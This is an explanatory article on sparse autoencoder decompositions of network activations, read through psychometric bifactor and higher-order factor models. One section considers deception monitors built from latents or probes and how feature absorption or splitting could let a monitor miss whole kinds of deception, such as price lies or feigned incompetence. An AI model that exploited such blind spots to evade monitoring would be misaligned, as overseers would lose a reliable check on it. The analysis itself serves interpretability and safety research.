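# Nested concepts in neural network interpretability: what bifactor and higher-order factor models show about sparse decompositions

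## Nested concepts and the decomposition of network activations

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A widely used approach splits the activations into a sum of simpler parts, hoping that each part will match one concept a person can recognise. But concepts can be nested. For example, every labrador is a dog, and every lie about a price is a deception. These decompositions often keep the specific concept but damage the general one, which matters when a safety monitor has to detect the general concept.

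Psychometrics, the field that infers mental traits from test scores, has worked on a similar problem since the 1930s. A pupil's marks in different subjects may reflect a general ability as well as narrower verbal or mathematical ones, and psychometricians use bifactor and higher-order models to separate the general trait from the specific ones. Researchers have fitted bifactor models to the test scores of many AI systems, but apparently not to the activations of a single network. Applying the models to activations is therefore an extrapolation, based on an equation that the two fields share.

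### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Interpreting this vector one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

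Most work therefore assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a direction may involve many neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state this linear representation hypothesis in a form equivalent to

$$a \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j$$

where $a$ is the activation, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the degree to which that feature is present. A feature here is a concept as the network itself represents it. The hypothesis has awkward cases: some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up a plane and does not fit on a single line.

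A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than $n$ features in that space by using directions that are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. This interference is small when features are rarely active.

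Shi and colleagues consider a minimal case with two independent features in a single dimension, each present with probability $p$. The network stores $a = f_1 - f_2$, so 1 signals the first feature and −1 signals the second. The positive part of $a$ recovers $f_1$, and the positive part of $-a$ recovers $f_2$. Both readouts fail only when the two features occur together and cancel to zero, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one input in ten thousand, and the readouts account for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout accounts for at most half, however rare the features are.

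### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool for finding a concept chosen in advance is a probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict the concept from activations. Most probes are linear, typically logistic regressions. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Linear probes can recover many properties of the inputs even from networks with random, untrained weights.

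A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its units are latents, and it works in two steps. An encoder computes a value for each latent, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

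ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either fires with a positive value or contributes nothing. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, together with its bias, determines when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction the latent adds when it fires. Training sets the row and the column independently, so the cases on which a latent fires and the direction it adds can represent different concepts.

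In the original recipe, training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the number of nonzero latents. The gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't minimize it directly, and the penalty instead uses L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values. Latent values of (0, 3, 0, 0.5) have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents on each token.

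Sparsity is necessary because a dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has entries, so without it many combinations of latents would rebuild the same vector. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer model with 512 neurons in the layer of interest and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. In the run they studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction kept 79% of that layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured by loss. Cunningham and colleagues developed the method for language models in parallel, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Dictionaries have since grown to tens of millions of latents. Researchers choose these sizes, and each latent is only a candidate for a feature, so the sizes are weak evidence of how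 many features a network has.

### Parents and children

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define nesting by implication. Feature $f_1$ is the parent of feature $f_2$, and $f_2$ its child, if

$$f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$$

that is, if the parent is present every time the child is. The relation normally runs one way: a labrador guarantees a dog, while a dog may be a poodle. The definition applies to features inside the network. That labradors are dogs is a fact about the meaning of words, and whether a given model activates a dog feature at every mention of a labrador is something an experiment has to settle.

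Correlation is a weaker relation than nesting. "Hospital" and "nurse" often appear in the same text, but each also occurs without the other, so neither is the parent. Correlated features cause a different problem, because a dictionary with too few latents may merge them into one latent. Shi and colleagues review this error, which is called hedging.

Composition is easy to confuse with nesting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colours and shapes, which vary independently. An SAE can use one fewer active latent by learning "red triangle" as a single latent instead of activating "red" and "triangle" separately. Because a red triangle is red and is a triangle, the combined latent looks like a child of both. The two cases differ in which features the network itself has. In composition, the network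 has separate features for red and triangle, and the SAE creates the combination. In true nesting, the network also has a feature for the child, such as a direction for whatever distinguishes a labrador from other dogs. A researcher cannot always tell the two cases apart from the latents alone.

### Splitting and absorption

SAEs mishandle nested features in two main ways. The first is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues named in 2023 after comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activations. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a scheme that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. Three latents responded to it in the dictionary with 4,096, and many more did in the dictionary with 16,384. Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third fired on base64 strings that decode to readable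 text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for and did not recognize at first.

"Towards Monosemanticity" understandably treats feature splitting as a gain in resolution. It conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of fine features, and that a small dictionary gives a usable summary of that set. It also reports that the refinement does not form a tree, since latents at one dictionary size can both split and merge at the next.

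Bussmann and colleagues stress that a larger dictionary can lose the latent for a general concept. A small dictionary may have a latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The network may still rely on the general concept, but the larger dictionary represents it only implicitly, as a component shared by the directions of the narrower latents. This matters more when the concept is split into many latents or when those latents are hard to find. Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for words beginning with L had split into one for capital L and one for lower-case l. They saw little harm in this because both were easy to identify, but a split into hundreds of latents would be a greater problem.

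In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a subtler fault, which they named feature absorption. Suppose a latent fires on female names such as Mary, Jane, Sarah and Lily, and a larger dictionary adds a latent for Lily alone. The new latent's decoder direction includes the "female name" direction along with whatever is particular to Lily, and the general latent stops firing on Lily. A sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because one active latent can reconstruct the activation as well as two. Bussmann and colleagues observed the Lily example in a small model trained on children's stories when they went from 300 latents to 1,000.

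Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A complete split leaves no punctuation latent to trust, whereas absorption leaves a latent that still fires on female names and on little else. Reading the texts where this latent fires most strongly will reveal nothing wrong, because its precision is high. Its recall is not high, but finding the names it misses requires an independent list of female names.

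### The equation shared with factor analysis

Factor analysis is the statistical method behind the psychometric models. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning*, write it as

$$x = Wh + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a vector of observed variables such as one pupil's test scores, $h$ holds the hidden factors, $W$ holds the loadings that link factors to scores, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. An SAE fits the same template. Its decoder equation, with the reconstruction error $e = a - \hat a$ put back in, reads

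$$a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e$$

which is again an observed vector equal to weights times hidden variables plus a remainder, apart from a constant. A token takes the place of the pupil, the entries of its activation take the place of the scores, and each latent's decoder direction plays the part of a column of loadings.

Factor analysis and SAEs make different assumptions about the hidden variables. Factor analysis usually has fewer factors than observed variables and gives every pupil some amount of each factor, whereas an SAE has more latents than the activation has entries and sets nearly all of them to zero on any one token. Dense factors can also be rotated into other factors that fit the data equally well. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (2022) explains that requiring most hidden variables to be zero rules out many of these alternatives.

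Here, a general trait is a hidden variable that contributes to every observed variable. It acts on them directly in bifactor models and through narrower traits in higher-order models. An SAE's loss does not require the SAE to learn such a variable.

### What a monitor of deception would need

Deception, for example, is a parent concept whose children include lying about a price, forging a record, hiding a mistake from a supervisor and feigning incompetence in a test. Does a decomposition of the network's activations yield one part that is active for all of them?

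Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring among the things a good decomposition should make possible. A later Anthropic team found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that they described as responding to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy. Setting selected latents to chosen values changed the model's outputs in ways that matched the descriptions. Shi and colleagues point out that these were selected successes and that the work did not measure how well the latents detect such behavior. A latent can fire on deceptive text and influence deceptive output while missing whole categories of deception.

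Averages can hide this. Suppose lies about prices make up 2% of the deceptive statements in a test set, and a specialised latent has absorbed them. A monitor that uses only the general latent could catch 98% of the deception in the test but none of the lies about prices. If the model is then deployed as a sales agent, lies about prices may make up most of its deception. If the general latent split completely into specialised ones, the monitor would have latents for known kinds of deception but none for a new kind. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where users need confidence that a latent tracks the whole behaviour.

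A researcher could train a probe for deception instead of using latents. The evidence so far favours this approach for concepts someone has already named. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues across 500 concepts, which Shi and colleagues review, supervised methods detected concepts better than SAE latents did. But a probe learns from the kinds of deception that people thought to label, so researchers would still need to test whether it also fires on other kinds, just as they would with a latent that seems to represent deception in general. Absorption does leave the information in the reconstruction, and a researcher could recover the parent by measuring how far the reconstructed activation points along the deception direction. But they would first have to find that direction by another method, even though the decomposition was meant to find it.

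The network may also have no general feature for deception and represent only the separate kinds. A dictionary that returned only children would then be accurate. We cannot tell which explanation is correct from the absence of a deception latent in the dictionary alone.

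## Bifactor and higher-order models of general and specific traits

Psychologists met the problem of general and specific traits when they studied school marks. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others, either because a general ability helps with every subject or because several narrower abilities are correlated. Over about fifty years, psychologists turned these explanations into equations that predict how strongly any two tests should correlate.

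Below, "item" means a single question or a short test. All item scores and factors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When an item's factors are uncorrelated, its loading on each factor equals its correlation with that factor.

### Spearman's general factor

The subject begins with Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Six measures of school performance, including French, mathematics and music, all correlated positively with one another. The correlations ran from 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination to 0.83 between classics and French. Spearman's explanation was a single general ability:

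$$x_i = g_i\,G + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$, $G$ is the general factor, $g_i$ is the item's loading on it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever affects only that item. Two items correlate only because both depend on $G$, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. French had a loading of 0.88 and music 0.65, and their product, 0.57, is the correlation Spearman observed between them.

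The model makes a strict prediction about any four items. Writing $r_{12}$ for the correlation between items 1 and 2, it requires

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24}$$

because each side is the product of the same four loadings. Cyril Burt showed with a larger set of data that real tests break this rule: some pairs correlate much more strongly than a general factor alone would allow. By 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that groups of tests share something besides $G$.

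Suppose a made-up test has three verbal, three numerical and three spatial items. Any two items in the same group correlate at 0.49. Verbal items correlate with numerical ones at 0.27 and with spatial ones at 0.24, and numerical items correlate with spatial ones at 0.21. If items 1 and 2 are verbal and items 3 and 4 are numerical, the left side of the equation is 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, and the right side is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07, so a single factor cannot produce these correlations.

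Godfrey Thomson doubted that a general ability explained why test scores correlate. He proposed that the mind contains many small independent units and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 units and each test score is the sum of a random 50, two tests will share about 25 units and correlate at about 0.5, even though no unit needs to enter every test. A general factor can therefore describe a set of correlations accurately without corresponding to any single thing in the mind. The same objection applies equally to the later models.

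### Holzinger's bifactor model

Karl Holzinger kept Spearman's general factor and added a factor for each group of similar tests. Swineford (1966), in *Factor Analysis by Karl J. Holzinger*, traces the development of this bifactor method out of Spearman's theory. Holzinger and Swineford had published it in 1937. An item in group $k$ has the equation

$$x_i = g_i\,G + s_i\,S_k + \varepsilon_i$$

where $S_k$ is the specific factor for the group and $s_i$ is the item's loading on it. All the factors are uncorrelated. In words, a verbal item reflects general ability, something that verbal items share beyond general ability, and a remainder of its own.

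In a bifactor model, items from different groups share only the general factor $G$, so they correlate at $g_i g_j$. Items from the same group also share a specific factor, so they correlate at $g_i g_j + s_i s_j$. Correlations across groups therefore give the general loadings, and the excess correlation within each group gives the specific loadings.

In the bifactor model, the specific factor $S_k$ for the verbal group is the part of verbal performance that general ability does not predict, which differs from verbal ability in the everyday sense. A pupil who is excellent at everything, but no better at verbal items than general ability would suggest, has an average score on $S_k$.

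Most psychometricians call $S_k$ a group factor. In *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005) reserve "specific factor" for a lasting peculiarity of one item, such as an unusual word, and distinguish it from random error, which would not recur if the pupil took the test again. Data from a single sitting usually can't separate the two, so $\varepsilon_i$ here includes both.

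The bifactor model had little influence for decades. Louis Thurstone's rival approach had drawn attention away from the general factor. Reise (2012), in *The Rediscovery of Bifactor Measurement Models*, describes the bifactor model as more than 70 years old and says researchers had only recently taken it up again.

### Correlated factors and the higher-order model

Thurstone proposed in 1938 that people have seven primary mental abilities and no general one. These abilities were uncorrelated at first, but Thurstone later allowed them to correlate. The equation for an item became

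$$x_i = b_i\,N_k + \varepsilon_i$$

where $N_k$ is a narrow factor, such as verbal ability, and $b_i$ is the item's loading on it. In this model a verbal item reflects verbal ability and nothing else that other items share. It correlates with a numerical item because people with high verbal ability tend to have high numerical ability too.

The made-up test fits this description exactly. If every item loads 0.7 on its narrow factor, two items in the same group correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the verbal and numerical factors correlate at 0.56, a verbal and a numerical item correlate at 0.49 × 0.56, or about 0.27. The other correlations follow if the verbal and spatial factors correlate at 0.48 and the numerical and spatial factors at 0.42.

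But why should the narrow factors correlate at all? The higher-order model adds a general factor one level up:

$$N_k = c_k\,G + \sqrt{1-c_k^2}\;S_k$$

The loading $c_k$ measures how strongly the narrow factor depends on $G$, and $S_k$ is the part of the narrow factor that is uncorrelated with $G$. The square root keeps the variance of $N_k$ at 1, because $G$ contributes $c_k^2$ and $S_k$ contributes the rest. In the example, the verbal, numerical and spatial factors have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on $G$. The correlations between the factors are the pairwise products of these loadings, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

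This success is less impressive than it looks, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, as long as no loading comes out above 1. With three narrow factors, the general factor is only a compact way to describe how they correlate. With four, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model could fail to fit the data.

### The Schmid-Leiman transformation

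In 1957 Schmid and Leiman showed how to rewrite a higher-order model in the form of a bifactor model. The derivation takes one step. Put the equation for $N_k$ into the equation for the item:

$$x_i = b_i c_k\,G + b_i\sqrt{1-c_k^2}\;S_k + \varepsilon_i$$

This has the same form as Holzinger's equation. The item's general loading is its loading on the narrow factor times g, where g is the narrow factor's loading on the general factor. Its specific loading is its loading on the narrow factor times √(1 − g²). If a verbal item loads 0.7 on the verbal factor, and that factor loads 0.8 on the general factor, the item's general loading is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and its specific loading is 0.7 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.42.

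| Items | Loading on narrow factor | Narrow factor's loading on $G$ | General loading | Specific loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Numerical | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Spatial | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The transformation splits the variance each item shares with other items into two parts without changing the total. The squares of 0.56 and 0.42 add up to 0.49, the square of the original 0.7. The remaining 0.51 of the item's variance is still unique to that item.

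The choice of model changes what a group's factor stands for. In the higher-order model, the verbal factor's variance is 64% general and 36% verbal in this example. The bifactor model's verbal factor contains only the verbal 36%. Two researchers who each report a pupil's score on "the verbal factor" may therefore be reporting different quantities. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment in Chinese compulsory education* draws the same contrast between the models for a mathematics test with five domains.

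### The proportionality constraint

The Schmid-Leiman formulas have a side effect. Dividing an item's general loading by its specific loading cancels $b_i$:

$$\frac{g_i}{s_i} = \frac{c_k}{\sqrt{1-c_k^2}}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the item, so every item in a group must have the same ratio of general to specific loading. This requirement is called the proportionality constraint. In the example, the ratio is 1.33 for all verbal items, 0.98 for all numerical items and 0.75 for all spatial items. One verbal item may have higher loadings than another on both factors, but its general loading cannot be larger relative to its specific loading.

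A bifactor model lets the ratio of general to specific loading vary among items in the same group, whereas a higher-order model requires it to be the same. For example, a logic puzzle told as a story might depend heavily on general ability and only slightly on verbal skill, while a spelling test in the same group might do the opposite. With nine items in three groups of three, the bifactor model has 27 free parameters (nine general loadings, nine specific loadings and nine residual variances), and the higher-order model has 21. The difference is six because the higher-order model constrains two of the ratios in each group to equal the third.

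SAS's *The CALIS Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, works through this on nine of Thurstone's tests, which also fall into three groups. The example fits a higher-order model, a bifactor model, and then the bifactor model with the six constraints. The constrained version has 21 parameters and fits exactly as well as the higher-order model. Its loadings also match those from the Schmid-Leiman formulas, apart from rounding and arbitrary signs. In the higher-order model, for example, the vocabulary test loads 0.914 on its narrow factor, which loads 0.822 on the general factor. The product of the two, 0.751, is the test's general loading in the constrained bifactor model.

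Without the constraints, the loadings of individual tests change considerably. In the group that contains Letter Series and Pedigrees, the bifactor model gives Letter Series a general loading of 0.57 and a specific loading of 0.73, and gives Pedigrees 0.66 and 0.25. The ratios of general to specific loading are about 0.8 and 2.7, while the higher-order model forces both to 1.4. The bifactor model fits the nine tests only modestly better, so these differences may partly reflect chance in a sample of 213. *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model* (2016) notes that the misfit of the higher-order model is strongly related to how much the data violate the constraints.

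Yung, Thissen and McLeod proved in 1999 that every higher-order model is a bifactor model with proportionality constraints, or the equivalent with more layers. The construction in the SAS example follows theirs. They also proved that any unconstrained bifactor model is equivalent to a higher-order model with added direct paths from the general factor to the items. Suppose one verbal item in the example had a general loading of 0.66 instead of 0.56, with its specific loading still 0.42. A higher-order model could represent this item by keeping the path through verbal ability, which contributes 0.56, and adding a direct path of 0.10 from the general factor.

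### Direct and indirect effects

The two models differ in meaning because a bifactor model includes a direct path from general ability to each item, while in a higher-order model general ability can affect an item only through a narrower ability.

If two pupils have the same verbal ability $N_k$ but one has much higher general ability, the higher-order model predicts that they will do equally well, on average, on every verbal item, because general ability affects scores on these items only through verbal ability. If the pupil with higher general ability does better on some verbal items, the higher-order model is wrong about those items. A bifactor model can accommodate the result by giving those items relatively larger general loadings.

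The models also suggest different interpretations of the general trait. In a bifactor model, the general factor is a distinct trait that each item measures directly to some degree. In a higher-order model, items provide information about the general factor only through the narrower abilities, and the factor may be a cause of those abilities or merely a name for what they have in common.

In the nine-item example, however, both descriptions predict exactly the same correlations, so collecting more scores would not help to choose between them. A violation of proportionality would be evidence against a purely indirect effect, but when the constraint holds, only another kind of evidence could show which description is right. The obvious choice would be an experiment that changed general ability while holding the narrow abilities fixed. Nobody can do this to a pupil, but it is easier to imagine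 with a neural network, because researchers can alter its activations directly. They would first need to know which directions to alter.

### Parents and children among factors

Real hierarchies can have more than two levels, since a factor such as verbal ability might itself divide into vocabulary and comprehension. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, give a definition that covers any number of layers and includes the bifactor model as the two-layer case. One factor must load on every item. For any two factors, either one loads only on items that the other also loads on, or they share no items. A factor is the child of another if its items are a subset of the other's, with no third factor in between.

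This use of "child" differs from the one in interpretability, where a child feature can be present only if its parent is. Here the factors are uncorrelated, so a pupil's general ability does not predict the pupil's score on the verbal specific factor, which may be high when general ability is low. However, every item that loads on the verbal factor also loads on the general factor. Applying factor models to features therefore requires care about whether "child" refers to a relation between scores or between item loadings.

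Qiao and colleagues also work out when such a hierarchy can be recovered from data. A parent must have at least two children, because a parent and an only child can be combined in infinitely many ways that fit the data equally well. Every factor needs at least three items, and a factor with children needs at least seven. The nine-item example only just meets these requirements.

Qiao and colleagues' main complaint is that when researchers do not know the groups in advance, they commonly fit a higher-order model and apply the Schmid-Leiman transformation to it. This produces a bifactor solution that obeys the proportionality constraint even if the true loadings do not. Qiao and colleagues propose a method without this constraint and prove that, under certain conditions, it finds the true hierarchy as the sample grows. One condition is that no two items in a group have proportional loadings,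 so the proof does not cover data that a higher-order model generated exactly, such as the nine-item example. The method could still work on such data, because the condition is sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary for the method.

### How much of a score is general

Most people who use a test never see its loadings. They add up the item scores and treat the total as a measure of something. Three numbers derived from a bifactor model help show what the total measures. According to *Evaluating bifactor models*, researchers often report that a bifactor model fits better than competing models without calculating such numbers.

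Omega hierarchical, written $\omega_h$, is the share of the variance of the total score $X$ that is due to the general factor. Total omega, $\omega$, is the share due to the general and specific factors together. Explained common variance (ECV) ignores the total score and gives the general factor's share of the variance that the factors explain in the separate items:

$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2 + \sum_k\left(\sum_{i\in k} s_i\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \mathrm{ECV} = \frac{\sum_i g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2 + \sum_i s_i^2}$$

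In the example the nine general loadings add up to 4.41, whose square is 19.45. The specific loadings add up to 1.26 for the verbal items, 1.50 for the numerical and 1.68 for the spatial, and the squares of these three sums come to 6.66 in all. The nine remainders contribute 0.51 each, or 4.59. The variance of the total score is therefore 30.70, and dividing gives

$$\omega_h = \frac{19.45}{30.70} \approx 0.63, \qquad \omega = \frac{26.11}{30.70} \approx 0.85$$

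The squared general loadings add up to 2.19 and the squared specific loadings to 2.22, so ECV is 2.19/4.41, or about 0.50.

A total omega of 0.85 means that 15% of the variance in pupils' totals comes from random error and features specific to single items. If the items are a fair sample of a larger pool, 0.85 is also the squared correlation between this total and the total a pupil would get on the whole pool. The score is therefore fairly dependable, but total omega doesn't identify what it measures. Omega hierarchical indicates how well the total measures general ability. Here 63% of the variance is general, so the total correlates with general ability at about 0.80. Another 22% reflects verbal, numerical and spatial factors. An ECV of 0.50 means that, across individual items, the specific factors together account for as much of the shared variance as the general factor does.

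The gap between 0.50 and 0.63 arises because the general factor pushes all nine items in the same direction, so its contributions add up across nine items, while those of each specific factor add up across only three. A test's total score can therefore reflect mostly the general factor even when each item reflects that factor no more than its specific factor. Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, calculated both measures for 120 invented tests. When every item loaded 0.5 on the general factor and 0.5 on a group factor, ECV was 0.50 regardless of the number of items. Omega hierarchical was 0.64 for nine items in three groups and 0.78 for eighteen items in six groups. In one extreme case, with eighteen items that loaded 0.3 on the general factor and 0.6 on one of six group factors, the general factor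 explained only 20% of the common variance but half the variance of the total score.

Zinbarg and colleagues point out that a test can be reliable without measuring any general factor. If the three narrow factors in the example were uncorrelated, total omega would still be 0.74, because each group of items measures its own ability well, but omega hierarchical would be zero. Test developers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the average covariance between items. Alpha is about 0.80 for the original example, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that the total is 80% general ability.

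Researchers often assume that a test measures one thing and then estimate how that thing relates to an outcome. ECV helps predict the error this assumption causes. Reise and colleagues found that the estimates were too small when ECV was low. With a true effect of 0.50 and three groups of three items, the one-factor model gave 0.45 when ECV was 0.50, and 0.35 when ECV was 0.20. Adding more groups of the same size reduced the error, because a larger proportion of the correlations then came from the general factor alone. With six groups of three items, the estimate at an ECV of 0.20 rose from 0.35 to 0.41.

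Researchers have settled on rough thresholds by convention. *Depersonalization and depressive symptoms in two online samples*, which tests a 14-item questionnaire, requires an omega hierarchical of at least 0.50 and an ECV of at least 0.70. The made-up ability test would meet the first threshold but not the second. These results don't contradict each other, because the two statistics measure different things.

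The questionnaire as a whole did very well, with an omega hierarchical of 0.91 and an ECV of 0.84. The results for its two subscales, Detachment and Emotional Numbness, depended on the model. In the bifactor model, which assigns the general variance to a general factor, the specific factor for Detachment accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in its subscale score, and the one for Emotional Numbness accounted for 31%. Both subscales looked sound in a model with two correlated factors and no general one, which the study recommends as the main way to score the questionnaire. Both analyses used the same answers to the items. Detachment looked substantial in the correlated-factor model because its factor there included the variance it shared with the rest of the questionnaire.

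## How reliably factor analysis tells the two models apart

The choice of model can change what a study concludes, as it did for the Detachment subscale. Researchers usually fit both models and keep the one that fits better. They can choose the wrong model this way, because bifactor models tend to fit well even when something else produced the data.

Research on mental disorders shows how one-sided the comparison can be. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (Greene, Eaton and colleagues, 2019) covers 56 studies from 2010 to October 2017 that compared a bifactor model of mental disorders with a correlated-factors model. The bifactor model fit better in 95% of them. Many researchers took such results as evidence for a "p factor", a general tendency towards mental disorder of every kind.

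### Why bifactor models fit so well

The first reason is arithmetical. A bifactor model drops the higher-order model's proportionality constraint, and removing a constraint can never make the best fit worse. Researchers therefore use fit indices that penalise extra parameters. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln L + q\ln N$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, $q$ is the number of free parameters and $N$ is the sample size. A lower value of the criterion is better. With six extra parameters and 213 pupils, as in the SAS example, a bifactor model must reduce the first term by more than 6 × ln 213, or about 32, to have the lower value.

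The second reason is that real data contain small complications that neither model describes. Suppose one verbal item and one numerical item both have long instructions, and so correlate slightly more than the factors imply. A bifactor model can account for part of this extra correlation by raising the two items' general loadings and lowering their specific ones. A higher-order model can't, because an item's two loadings have to rise and fall together. The bifactor model then fits better, even though long instructions have nothing to do with general ability.

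A large sample makes this worse, because misfit grows in proportion to $N$ while the BIC penalty grows only with $\log N$. Suppose the bifactor model reduces misfit by 0.002 per pupil. With 213 pupils the total reduction is about 0.4, far less than the penalty, so BIC favors the higher-order model. With 40,000 pupils the reduction is 80 and the penalty is about 64, so BIC favors the bifactor model. Nobody has run this comparison on a network's activations, but with billions of activation vectors almost any complication would be enough to favor the bifactor model.

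Greene and colleagues simulated data from three correlated factors, using parameters from an influential study in which the bifactor model had fitted better. Some data sets had no complications, and others had one, either an item that loaded on two factors or a correlation between the remainders of two items. These complications had strengths of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, and the samples ranged from 500 to 40,000. More often than not, the fit indices failed to identify the correlated-factors model, and no index was reliable in every scenario. In one scenario the indices favoured the bifactor model fairly, according to a test of whether the two models were equivalent.

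Because there were only three factors, a higher-order model would have fitted these data about as well as the correlated-factors model did. The warning therefore also applies to choosing between bifactor and higher-order models.

### The dispute over fitting propensity

A third reason may be "fitting propensity", a term Kristopher Preacher introduced in 2006 for a model's tendency to fit many different patterns of data, including random ones. More parameters increase it, but the form of the equations can matter too. The curves $y = a + bx$ and $y = a\sin(bx)$ both have two parameters, yet the second can pass close to almost any set of points if $b$ is large enough. An index that only counts parameters would treat the two curves as equally flexible.

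Bader and Moshagen tested in 2022 whether bifactor models have this kind of hidden flexibility. They used three million random covariance matrices with only positive correlations, one million each for tests of 9, 16 and 30 items. One of their two studies compared 25 exploratory and confirmatory models, and the other compared 14 confirmatory models, including one-factor, correlated-factors, bifactor and higher-order ones. The models differed in how well they fitted, but two indices that adjust for the number of parameters, RMSEA and TLI, removed most of the difference. Bader and Moshagen concluded that the bifactor model was no more flexible than its parameter count implied, and that these indices allowed a fair comparison.

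In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues reject that conclusion. The competing models had different numbers of parameters, so the design could not isolate the effect of their form. Bader and Moshagen also kept only the matrices on which the fitting procedure converged for every model. In the second study, this discarded about 33% of the 9-item matrices, 62% of the 16-item ones and 78% of the 30-item ones. The ranking of the models also depended on the RMSEA cut-off. For nine items, the bifactor model ranked first of three at a cut-off of 0.30 and last at 0.40. Both cut-offs allow far worse fit than researchers would accept.

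In their own simulation, Bonifay and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters. They drew 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 items, this time allowing negative correlations, and counted how often each model reached an arbitrary level of fit. Among three bifactor models with 48 parameters each, the one with three specific factors reached it for 41.7% of the matrices, the one with four for 35.0% and the one with five for 29.6%.

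The order follows from how many pairs of items the specific factors cover. Sixteen items form 120 pairs, and a specific factor can adjust the correlation only for pairs inside its own group. Three groups of six, five and five items contain 15 + 10 + 10 = 35 such pairs, while the five smaller groups contain only 18. A researcher who uses fit to choose the number of specific factors may therefore choose too few.

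The other comparisons were less unfavorable to the bifactor model. An exploratory model with two factors and no preset groups reached the threshold for 43.5% of the matrices, compared with 31.4% for a bifactor model with the same number of parameters. The bifactor model did fit 6.8% of the matrices that the exploratory model could not, which is surprising for a model meant to test a theory. A variant of the bifactor model and a model with five correlated factors fitted almost equal shares of the matrices, though partly different ones. So two models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility, but the bifactor model is not always the more flexible one.

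Neither side settles the choice between bifactor and higher-order models. Bonifay and colleagues did not compare them, and an ordinary pair can't have equal numbers of parameters because of the proportionality constraint. Bader and Moshagen compared them only on positive correlations, which suits ability tests better than activations, whose entries can correlate negatively. Greene and colleagues' evidence is more troubling for everyday use because their data have a plausible structure with something small added, much like the data researchers actually collect.

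### Predicting an outcome with the wrong model

Researchers often use the factors to predict something else, such as later exam results. An earlier simulation had found that the higher-order model estimated the factors' effects on such outcomes more accurately than the bifactor model, but all its data satisfied the proportionality constraint. Wen, Tang and Gu (2019), in *A general simulation comparison of the predictive validity*, repeated the simulation and added data that violated the constraint. Their test had three groups of four items. All twelve items had the same general loading, while the specific loadings within each group were 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They varied the general loading, the true effects and the sample size, and generated 1,000 samples for each of 36 combinations.

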